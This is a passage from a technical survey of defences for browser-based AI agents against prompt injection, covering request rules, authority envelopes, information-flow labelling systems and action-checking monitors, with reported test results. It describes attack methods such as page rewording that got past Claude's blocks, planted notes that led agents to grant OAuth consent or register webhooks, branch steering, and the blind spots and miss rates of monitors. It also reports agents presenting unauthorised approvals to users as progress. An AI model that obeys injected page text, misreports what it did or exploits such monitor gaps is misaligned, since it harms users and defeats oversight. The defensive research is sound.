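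Better training would have solved only part of the problem. Claude at first blocked some actions, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders. LayerX got past these blocks by having its own extension change the wording on the page so that sharing a file looked harmless. A better-trained model might have detected the deception. But training would not have stopped Claude's extension from accepting instructions from the wrong sender, and the July flaw worked with whichever Claude model the user had selected. LayerX recommends that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once, and that the extension verify who is sending it instructions. A vendor can do both without anyone else's cooperation. It should also ensure that only the user can turn on a mode that skips approvals.

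### Rules for network requests

Site grants are coarse partly because a browser cannot easily determine what a click will do. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that the same click command may follow a link or delete an account. A rule that allowed clicks only in certain parts of the screen would be useless once the page changed.

Blocking certain addresses does not solve this either. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from going directly to a website, but the agent reached it through a search engine. Their system, a Chrome extension, checks the network requests that result from clicks rather than the clicks themselves. To place an order, the browser has to send the shop a request, however the user or agent got to the button. On a given site, that request normally has a recognisable form, different from the request to view a basket.

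Someone has to tell the browser which request is which. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to their meanings, much as a site might document its services for programmers. The site or another trusted party also writes a set of rules, such as "view the basket" or "place an order up to a maximum amount". For a request to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for no more than $50, the system would then work as follows:

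1. A language model reads the user's request and names the sites the task needs, in this case Amazon.
2. It chooses the smallest set of Amazon's rules that would let the agent finish, and fills in the maximum of $50.
3. The user sees the rules and approves or changes them.
4. The extension checks every request the agent's browser sends and blocks those the rules do not allow.

Like Chrome's gating function, the model that chooses the rules receives no web page content. Once the user approves the rules, only the user can change them. The extension can also count requests, since an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise place two orders of $49.

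Meng and colleagues tested how well three models from 2025 chose rules for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and software-development sites. GPT-5.1 chose the wrong set of rules for eight tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for five and Claude Opus 4.5 for two. The models did worse when they also had to fill in limits, such as a maximum price or a quantity, getting both the rules and the values right in 26 to 31 of 32 shopping tasks.

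Granting the agent too much permission is riskier than granting it too little. In one case, a model confused a wish list with a shopping basket and gave the agent permission to fill the basket. In another, it left out the permission to rename a list, which would only have stopped the task. The user might catch either mistake during approval in step 3, but the researchers did not test this.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed the worst case, an attacker in full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The attacks included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker as a collaborator, while the user's task was only to comment on a reported issue or vote for it. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Loading a series of pages took 7% to 15% longer with ceLLMate, depending on the length of the sitemap, which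 would hardly be noticeable beside the model's own processing time.

All twelve blocked attacks required a request that the rules plainly excluded, so the result shows only that the blocking works. The researchers did not measure how often a real agent would finish its tasks under such rules. ceLLMate also cannot interpret the live connections that many sites use for instant updates, and it gives less protection on sites whose sitemap is missing or incomplete. Its protection depends on the assumption that no malicious extension is interfering with its requests. Meng and colleagues remark that a user with such an extension faces more serious problems than prompt injection. That assumption looks less safe after LayerX's disclosure, and building the check into the browser itself would remove the need for it.

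### When an allowed request carries an attacker's choice

Suppose the rules allow the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and an attacker posts a comment that leads it to paste private code into its reply. The request goes to a permitted site and performs a permitted action, so ceLLMate allows it. Similarly, an agent with permission to spend $50 on a coffee maker could buy whichever one a planted review recommended.

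Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their system checks whether the rules permit a request, not whether untrusted text influenced it. Zverev and colleagues make the same criticism and propose that websites label each element of a page by how trustworthy it is. Without such labels, a rule can still narrow the attacker's options by specifying more of the request. A rule that only limits the price lets the attacker choose the product. A rule that also named the product and the delivery address would leave the attacker very little to choose, but the user would have to know all of this before the agent started.

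### Checks at the receiving service

The website that receives a request can also compare it with the user's task. Md Imran Hossen of the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga tests this in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, published in October 2026, for actions that give someone lasting access to an account.

One was a consent grant, in which a user approves an outside application's access to their account on a page that names the application. With OAuth, the usual standard, the application doesn't receive the user's password. The other was the registration of a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends a copy of certain events, here a company's billing events. Both take one click or one short form, and both stay in force after the agent has stopped.

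Hossen ran agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, using an open-source browser framework. In the consent tests, the user asked only for a summary of a page. In the webhook tests, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide. Each time, the page contained a two-sentence note that presented the attacker's action as an ordinary step in the work, without telling the agent to ignore its task.

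The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs without a defence, granting consent in 53 and registering a webhook in 20. They then reported the approval to the user as progress. When a harmless note replaced the attack, the agents did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs.

Hossen then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written instruction that only the user's task, not page text, could authorise a grant. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded. Only one in ten succeeded with the same instruction on another version of the pages, which labelled the injected note as untrusted and used standard OAuth wording. Both rates are imprecise because each comes from ten runs, but the gap suggests that a test page can make a defence look more effective than it is by giving the model clues that a real attacker would leave out.

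The defence that worked had the service, rather than the model, decide whether to complete a request. Before the agent starts, the service receives an "authority envelope", a list of exactly what the user's task authorises. The envelope names the application and account for a consent grant, and the address for a webhook. The service completes a request only if it matches the envelope. If the task is only to write a summary, the envelope is empty and the service refuses every grant.

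| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 | Unauthorised action completed in 73 |
| Consent attack, written instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | Unauthorised action completed in 7 |
| Attack, check at the service | 70 | Agent sent the request in 70; service rejected all of them |
| User's task names the action, check at the service | 73 | Authorised action completed in 73 |

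The attacks misdirected the agents just as much with the check in place. The agents sent 103 requests in the 70 attack runs because some retried after a refusal, so the check has to hold on every attempt. It also has to compare details such as which account a request is for. When the task named one account and the request on the page was for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong one in all five runs, and the service refused each time. GPT-5.5 detected the difference and never tried in eight runs.

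Users could still be at risk after the service blocked an attack. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks it blocked, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access request as a next step. A user who trusted that answer could press the button the agent had failed to press, and the service would receive a genuine click. Hossen concludes that the service needs to tell the user about the refusal directly, not through the agent.

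### How far to trust the experiment

The experiment has one author, and no other group has reported repeating it. All the websites ran on his own computer, had no login, and did not ask for a password at approval. Some real services ask the user to sign in again before granting a sensitive permission, which would stop an agent that did not have the password.

The 73 successful attacks also repeat one note for each kind of action, so they include fewer than 73 distinct notes. In side tests on the labelled pages, an indirect note in small print worked in four of ten runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of ten on GPT-5.4. Both models in the main experiment now have successors, and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 is reportedly much better at ignoring hidden commands. Attackers may well no longer succeed every time.

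The check's own perfect score depends much less on the model, but it follows almost directly from the design, because an empty envelope matches nothing and the test site offered no other route to the action. The experiment adds evidence that agents repeatedly send such requests and that comparing a few details can separate them from legitimate ones.

Producing a correct envelope is the harder part, and the experiment assumed this was already done: all 73 authorised runs started with a correct one. Hossen wrote the envelope himself in some runs. In others, a simple program extracted it from the user's request, but the program recognised only the two task wordings he had prepared and returned an empty envelope for anything else.

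### Who would write the envelope for a vague task

In the webhook task, the user asked the agent to complete the pending setup steps in a guide, so the user did want it to do setup work. But the request contained no address. The attacker had written the address on the page.

Under Hossen's rule, this task has an empty envelope, so the service would refuse even an address from a legitimate guide. The user would have to repeat the request with the address in it. The only address listed in the experiment's guides was the attacker's, so the experiment did not measure how much legitimate work the rule would block.

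It is also unclear where the user would get the address. If they copy it from the hostile guide, they add the attacker's chosen address to the envelope themselves. A model that reads only the user's request has no address to extract. If the model also reads the guide, the guide's author can control what goes into the envelope.

An employer is better placed to supply the envelope, because it could draw on a list of the applications its staff may connect and the addresses that may receive its data. If it runs both the agent and the service, it can also arrange the private channel that the check requires. A person at home has nobody to do this for them. The vendor could ask them to approve the address, but then their safety depends on whether they can recognise a false one.

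ceLLMate has the same difficulty. Meng and colleagues reject a request to buy a coffee maker if it does not name a shop, and grant the agent no permissions. That is the safe response, but people often use an agent precisely because they don't want to look up the details.

### Tools that websites declare

WebMCP is a proposed web standard that would let websites describe their functions to agents. It takes its name from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. A shop's page could declare a tool called "add to basket", with a short description and a list of the inputs it needs, such as a product number and a quantity. The agent would call the tool instead of searching the page for the right button.

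Permissions could be much easier to write if websites offered tools for agents to call. The purpose of a click can be unclear, whereas a call to "add to basket" names the action, so the browser could allow that tool while withholding "place order". Meng and colleagues note that a sandbox could work at the level of tools if websites offered them through MCP. They expect this change to be slow, noting that most websites took about two decades to adopt TLS, which encrypts web connections.

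A tool's name and description come from the website, and the agent reads them as text. Chrome's guidance for developers warns that a malicious site can write a tool description that misdirects the agent, and that a tool's output can contain hostile instructions. Hostile output can come from honest sites too, since a tool that returns product reviews returns whatever the reviewers wrote. A hostile site could also declare a tool that requests more information than it needs, such as a home address to check a price.

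A label also does not guarantee what the code behind it does, so a tool called "view basket" might place an order. A browser can therefore use declared tools to limit an agent on a site whose operator the user trusts, but on an unknown site it should treat a declaration like any other text on the page. Even on a trusted site, the limit works only if the agent cannot click the site's ordinary buttons instead.

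### What a vendor can do without websites

Some of these limits need nothing from the websites the agent visits, while others are useless until those websites take part.

| Limit | What the website must do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of sites | Nothing | Any action on an allowed site |
| Signed-out browsing | Nothing | False information; leaks of what the user typed |
| Stored passwords withheld from the model | Nothing | Actions in accounts already signed in |
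| One-time approval tied to an action | Nothing | The user approves a harmful action |
| ceLLMate's request rules | Publish a sitemap, or let a trusted party write one | Harmful content in an allowed request |
| Authority envelope | Receive the envelope and check requests against it | A wrong envelope, or another route to the same result |
| WebMCP tools | Declare tools honestly | Hostile text in descriptions or outputs |

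A vendor working alone can control which sites the agent visits, which credentials and local files it can use, and how long each permission lasts. The vendor has much less control over which kinds of action the agent takes, because only the website's operator knows for certain what each request does.

Meng and colleagues allow for sitemaps written by outside maintainers, much as volunteers maintain the lists that ad blockers use. The researchers wrote one by hand for GitLab that covers 51 actions, but GitLab's public code made the work much easier. For a bank or a closed mail service, the vendor would have to infer what requests mean by watching them, and the map could go out of date whenever the site changed.

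The vendor could also run part of Hossen's check in the browser. A webhook registration contains the address, so the browser can compare that address with the user's request before sending the registration. A consent approval may contain too little for the browser to judge, because the service holds the record of which application is asking for access to which account. *The Agent Clicks Approve* therefore leaves that comparison to the service. The browser could still stop the agent at any consent page it recognised and leave the click to the user, but this would interrupt some legitimate tasks.

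Website owners have some reason to help, since a misdirected agent harms their customers. But few sites write sitemaps and few browsers read them, so small shops and browser makers have little reason to start. A vendor could first write rules for the few mail services and banks that most of its users have, where a wrong action does the most harm, and keep the agent signed out on sites without rules.

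## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A rule about requests, such as ceLLMate's, treats a useful comment on a GitLab issue the same as one full of private code. To tell them apart, the browser must track what the agent read before writing the comment and who may see the text the agent is about to send.

Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning described for ordinary programs in 1976, tracks where data came from and where it may go. Software outside the model labels each piece of data the agent handles, carries the labels over to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks them before each action. SOPGuard uses only website names as labels. The systems below use labels that also distinguish between parts of the same website.

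### Two labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data, and its value is either "trusted" or "untrusted". A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When a model produces something from several sources, the result takes the stricter value of each label:

- If any source is untrusted, the result is untrusted.
- Only someone who may read every source may read the result.

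In an example from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a summary of both ({A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}).

The agent's context, which is everything its model has received so far, also carries both labels. A single hostile review makes the whole context untrusted, because nobody can tell which words influenced the model's next output. As the agent reads more, the set of permitted readers can shrink but cannot grow.

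*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's latest message to an outsider. A detector might miss this instruction, but with labels, the email makes the context untrusted, and the software then blocks any message to an outside address, even if the model has been completely misled.

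The difficulty is that labels spread quickly. Most web pages contain something a stranger wrote, so an agent that read them in the ordinary way would need approval for almost everything it did after the first page.

### A planner that never reads untrusted text

One solution is to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The planning model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. A request to summarise the latest email would work as follows:

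1. The planning model outputs a command to fetch the email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1, and gives the planning model only that name.
3. The planning model outputs a command to have the quarantined model summarise VAR1.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and writes a summary, which the controller stores as VAR2.
5. The planning model outputs a command to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

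A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but the model that reads it cannot send or delete anything. Willison allowed the planning model to receive the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can check that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the planning model. The summary could also persuade the user to do something harmful.

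In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the gap with a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The planning model then carries out the plan the user wanted, but the document goes to the attacker.

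This is a data-flow attack, which changes the values an agent uses, whereas a control-flow attack changes which actions it takes. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains that CaMeL uses the two models to defend against control-flow attacks and adds labels, called capabilities, to defend against data-flow attacks.

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything else. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. If a recipient's address came from a set of notes, for example, it is untrusted, and a rule can require the user's approval before the program sends anything to it. However, somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that frequent approvals tire users.

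A program written in advance also works poorly for a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the necessary actions depend on what the list contains. Costa and colleagues call these tasks data-dependent. Their system, FIDES, developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time and hides only data that would make the context's labels stricter. If the planning model needs hidden data, it can query the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as a date. It can also read the data in full, but the context then takes on the data's labels and the agent can do less without approval.

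Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. Without the rules, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, which still had its hiding mechanism.

When both were subject to the rules, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. But Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, report that deterministic safeguards have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with that of unprotected agents.

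### Why a web page is harder to label

Each tool in AgentDojo has a fixed function. The tool for sending email does only that and has a separate field for the recipient, so a rule can refer to both the tool and the recipient. Emails also include the sender's address, which software can use to choose a label.

A browser provides much less information about where data came from and where it may go. On a shop's page, the price comes from the operator, the review comes from a stranger, and the card number belongs to the user, yet the browser assigns all three the same origin. The agent acts mainly by clicking, and the effect of a click depends on the page. To work out what a button does, a safeguard has to examine the page around it, which may include an attacker's text. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the web entanglement problem.

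*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, UCM, that avoids the problem by relying on the website's owner to mark untrusted regions. UCM replaces each marked region with a placeholder such as "user comment" before the agent sees the page. The agent can then query a quarantined model about the region. That model may answer only with true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a list, so its answers have no room for an instruction.

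On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it, but the typical cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high with UCM. On a working copy of GitLab, UCM made agents fail some tasks that required free text, such as explaining what feature an issue requested. Agents completed these tasks when the researchers let the quarantined model return text that the user had approved. In a separate test, no injected instruction succeeded against UCM.

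UCM is still vulnerable to data-flow attacks, as Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent might choose between several repositories by asking the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about each. An attacker who owns one repository can plant text that makes the model answer "yes", and the agent then acts on the wrong repository. UCM also does not stop private data from reaching the wrong reader.

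### Working out the labels from the page

Prismata, published in July 2026, needs no labels from the website. It relies on the tree of nested elements that makes up a web page. To judge a button, one of its models receives the user's task, the button's text and the chain of elements that contain the button, and nothing else on the page.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a hostile review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The review is not part of the chain leading to the account settings button, so it cannot influence how the model classifies that button. The model classifies it as unrelated to buying a bow tie, and Prismata disables it.

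Some buttons sit inside text written by strangers. For these, Prismata labels the nested page elements from the outside in, settling each layer's label before it reveals the next. A heading such as "Reviews" marks everything beneath it as user content, and no element can be more trusted than the one that contains it. Prismata adapted this rule from K. J. Biba's 1977 security model. Prismata then removes untrusted content that the task does not need and makes the remaining untrusted content read-only. Code outside the AI model rejects any attempt to click an element that Prismata has disabled.

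Villa and colleagues checked how often this could fail, using 5,664 real pages with 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 pieces (1.2%) contained something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier sign that untrusted content was coming. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and following them should not change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 were more serious. Language models identified the untrusted content, so these counts include their mistakes. The average is less reassuring because an attacker would look for the few weak places, although text in such a place can affect only the controls inside it.

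The main test used three kinds of hostile pop-up on copies of working websites, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent:

| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

With Prismata, the agent therefore failed to finish about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have finished on harmless pages. When attackers adapted their pop-ups over 20 tasks, they succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without Prismata and in none with it. Requests to models took about two and a half times as long in total with Prismata, though it runs some of them in parallel.

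The pop-ups all tried to make the agent click on or fill in hostile content, so the main test provides little evidence about the theft of private data through buttons that the task requires. Prismata keeps no list of permitted readers with which it could catch such a theft. It also handles only text. Villa and colleagues do not address false reviews that influence a purchase when the task involves reading reviews. Models choose the labels that the code enforces, so the protection is partly probabilistic.

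### A shop page in SPIDES

SPIDES, published in October 2026, tracks both the integrity of data and who may read it. The user keeps a list of websites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements of their own pages. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a shop page that contains three items:

- The product's name and price, £79.00, are trusted and public.
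- The latest review is untrusted and public. It gives the product five stars but also contains an instruction to email an outside address.
- The last four digits of a saved card are trusted, but only the user and the shop may read them.

The agent starts with a trusted context that anyone may read. SPIDES hides any item that would make either label stricter, so the agent sees the price but only placeholders for the review and the card.

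If the agent reveals the card but keeps the review hidden, its context remains trusted, but only the user and the shop may then read that context. If the agent reveals the review, the context becomes untrusted. The agent can often avoid this by having a quarantined model summarise the review and passing the hidden summary straight to the user. But if the user has asked it to buy the earbuds only when the latest review is good, the agent probably has to read the review.

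Before each action, SPIDES checks one or both of these rules:

- **Trusted action (P_T).** Neither the context nor the action's input may contain untrusted data. In symbols, I(context) = trusted, and I(x) = trusted for every item x in the input, where I is the integrity label.
- **Permitted flow (P_F).** The website that receives the text must be a permitted reader of everything that may have shaped it. In symbols, o ∈ R(context) ∩ R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ), where o is the receiving origin, R is the set of permitted readers, and x₁ to xₙ are the hidden items the agent has put into the text.

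Clicks, page visits and form submissions aimed at a trusted site must satisfy P_T, because they may use the authority of the user's account. Typing without submitting, and any click or submission aimed at a site outside the list, must satisfy at least one of P_T and P_F. If an action fails its check, SPIDES asks the user for approval. The agent can always read pages but can never run its own scripts.

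The table applies these rules to the shop page, supposing that it also has a "Buy" button:

| What the agent has revealed | Click "Buy" | Type into the shop's form | Type into another site's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The card | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The review | Needs approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| The card and the review | Needs approval | Allowed | Needs approval |

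In the second row, the agent can type the card's digits into another site's form without approval. Zverev and colleagues allow this because no attacker has influenced the agent at that point, and users often want their details carried from one site to another. The rule protects against injection, but it wouldn't catch an agent that chose the wrong form by mistake.

### The MicroNet test

To compare SPIDES with other defences, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They placed 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labelled their contents. The benchmark has 56 legitimate tasks, 22 of which require the agent to carry data between sites. It also has 56 attacks, half meant to make the agent take an unauthorised action and half targeting private data.

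The researchers ran each defence five times with each of five models. They assumed a worst-case adversary for the 50 attacks that inject instructions. Whenever such an instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's reply with actions that served the attacker. The other six attacks plant false data that the task depends on. The software could not predict which reply an attacker would want there, so it left the models' replies unchanged.

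The ranges below show the lowest and highest attack success rates among the five models. UCM+ is the researchers' extension of UCM, in which the quarantined model can write free text, which the agent never sees.

| Defence | 50 instruction attacks | 6 data attacks | All 56 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | 54.8–77.2% | 30.0–50.0% | 53.2–73.2% |
| UCM | 0% | 43.3–63.3% | 4.6–6.8% |
| UCM+ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
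| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% |

UCM's low overall failure rate depends on the mix of attacks. It stopped every injected instruction but failed against about half of the data attacks, so its failure rate would have been more than 20% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. SOPGuard did badly partly because it checks only transfers between sites, and many of MicroNet's attacks don't involve those.

SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the model:

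| Model | No defence | SPIDES | SOPGuard | UCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 93% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 90% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 66% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 58% | 49% |

With three of the models, SPIDES lowered the agent's completion rate by 5 to 11 percentage points. It raised the rate with Opus 5.5, but only because Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked some replies when the task's documents contained login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those documents from the main model. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

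UCM+ also blocked every attack, but SPIDES completed more tasks with every model. The comparison somewhat favours SPIDES, because its completion rates include tasks in which an ideal user approved every request, whereas UCM+ made no requests.

The zero for SPIDES is good evidence that its code enforces the rules correctly. It is weaker evidence of how SPIDES would perform on the open web, because the same people designed the system, designed the attacks and supplied the correct labels. Zverev was also a lead researcher on UCM, so the study compares two of his own systems.

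### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds whichever model drives the agent, but it depends on the labels. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any unlabeled element as trusted and public. This saves website owners work, but any element they forget to label is unprotected. If a shop adds a section for customers' questions and nobody labels it, SPIDES will pass a hostile question to the agent as trusted text.

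Website owners know which parts of their pages contain other people's text, and labelling those parts can take few rules. UCM needed only 15 to 30 for each of three large websites. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to write the rules from the structure of a page with all its text removed, it found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. SPIDES would treat each missed element as trusted.

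The user's list of trusted sites can also be wrong. SPIDES assumes that people have accounts only on the sites they have listed. If someone forgets to list a small online pharmacy, SPIDES would treat their prescriptions as public and ignore any labels the pharmacy supplied. Text from a hostile page could also lead the agent to place an order there without approval, provided the agent held no private data from elsewhere. Listing a dishonest site lets its operator mark hostile text as trusted. SPIDES can start from a public database of reputable sites, but that would help more with well-known sites than with a small pharmacy.

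SPIDES also requires the agent to work from a text description of the page's structure, without screenshots, though many agents use both. If the page has labels, regions of a screenshot can be hidden, and UCM masks such regions before it displays the page to the agent. But enforcing the rules about clicks also requires knowing which element each click will reach.

### Leaks within one site

The confidentiality labels in SPIDES can list only the user and whole websites as readers. On a social network, the user's private messages and public profile belong to the same origin, so the permitted-flow rule lets text pass between them.

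In one of the MicroNet attacks, a direct message tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard let the address through in all 25 runs because the address never left the site, while SPIDES stopped the attack in all 25. SPIDES's permitted-flow rule would have allowed the agent to type the address into the profile, but the agent could not then have clicked "Save changes", because that required a trusted context and the hostile message had made the context untrusted.

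That protection works only if the site has such a button. SPIDES assumes that a website does nothing consequential while the agent is typing, but an online document may save each word as it appears and show it to everyone with access. If a hostile comment has made the context untrusted, the permitted-flow rule would still let the agent type private text from the same site into a document that the attacker can read.

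Zverev and colleagues concede that their labels cannot tell authorised from unauthorised recipients on the same site, so an attack on private data may get through. Labels that name individual people, as in the example of A, B, C and D, would be more precise, but the website would have to supply the names, and the browser would need to know who could see each box on the page.

### Agents that work from screenshots

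Some agents receive only a picture of the screen and output the coordinates of each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the planner and quarantined-model design to such agents. The planning model never sees the screen. Before the task starts, it writes a complete plan with branches for different situations, such as whether a cookie banner appears. As the plan runs, a quarantined model examines each screenshot, finds the coordinates of buttons and answers the questions in the plan. An injected instruction therefore cannot add an action to the plan.

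These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan dealt with situations that did not arise in a given run.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks in web browsers, office software and other programs. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 57% with five attempts at each and 28% with one. The researchers emphasise the higher figure, but the lower one is more relevant to tasks such as paying a bill, which a user would not want an agent to attempt five times.

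The design also allows an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the quarantined model returns the advertisement's coordinates and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences against this. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code exposed a simple image advertisement but not a more elaborate one. Having a second model check the first also failed, because slight changes to an advertisement's pixels could mislead the first model without alerting the second.

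They left out the data-flow rules of CaMeL and FIDES because a click at given coordinates has no fixed meaning that a rule could use. They expect any defence against data-flow attacks on such agents to be probabilistic unless software can translate each click into the action it performs. A browser's own code can at least identify the element under each click, so a vendor that builds its agent into the browser is better placed to translate clicks than the maker of an agent that sees only the screen.

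## Checking an action before it is carried out

Permission rules and labels can establish that an action needs approval, but a person or a system still has to give it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill, and a false invoice in the mailbox leads the agent to enter a fraudster's account number. The browser's last chance to stop the payment is just before it sends the request. It can have a second model check the action, ask the user to confirm it, or leave the final step to the user.

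A second model compares the action with the user's request. It can check every click and catch actions that don't fit the request, such as emptying the mailbox during a bill payment. To catch a false account number, it would also need the supplier's real one.

Users who are asked to confirm an action often know things they never told the agent, such as the usual size of their bill, so they can catch mistakes as well as attacks. But they can judge only what the confirmation prompt shows them, and only if they read it.

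In a handover, the agent stops and the user completes the step on the website. Chrome can do this at a payment page, where its side panel offers a button labelled "Take over task". The user then sees the site's own page, with the amount and payee, instead of a summary. But the agent may already have filled in the form, and a user who trusts it may press "Pay" without checking. In Hossen's experiment, agents that had failed to press a consent button often told the user to approve the request instead.

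### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google calls its second model the User Alignment Critic. Parker describes how it checks each action:

1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action.
2. The Critic receives metadata about the action, but no unfiltered web content.
3. The Critic approves the action if it serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it otherwise.
4. After a veto, the Critic sends feedback to the planning model, which revises its plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

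The main advantage is that text on a page cannot reach the Critic directly. An attacker who has misled the planning model must still get the action past the Critic, which has not read the page. However, Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it includes a button's label or the text of a message, some of the attacker's words could still reach the Critic indirectly.

The disadvantage is that the Critic may lack the facts it needs. If the user asked the agent to pay the electricity bill, a payment of £140 fits the request whoever owns the account. The Critic could reject a payment above a limit the user had set, provided the metadata included the amount. But the correct amount and account number are usually on the bill, which the Critic can't read. It should therefore be better at catching an unrelated action than a wrong value in an expected one. Parker acknowledges that the Critic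 has less context but points out that it also has a simpler job.

Google does not appear to have published an error rate for the Critic. Berschadski wrote in August 2026 that it vetoes an attempted hijacking "instantly", but he gave no figures for how many harmful actions it approves or how many legitimate ones it blocks.

### A similar check with published error rates

The closest published comparison is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In its auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks most of the agent's risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could influence the classifier's decision.

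The classifier missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's request too broadly. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. A browser user's request to "sort out my subscriptions" could be misread in the same way.

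The classifier also can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text out of the classifier's input. Chrome's Critic probably has the same weakness.

Giving the checker everything the agent has read would not necessarily help. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the material it had read, its classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far. Facts from trusted sources were more useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a later test by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was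 public. A browser could similarly indicate to its checker whether the user had paid a particular account before, without showing it any page text.

The same post reports that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a test that included browser tasks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's coding tool let it act freely, and 5.83% when the tool reviewed its actions automatically. The review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest ones without it, so Anthropic's check had very few attacks to stop. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, not either company's extension, and OpenAI has since updated its review.

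### What makes a browser ask

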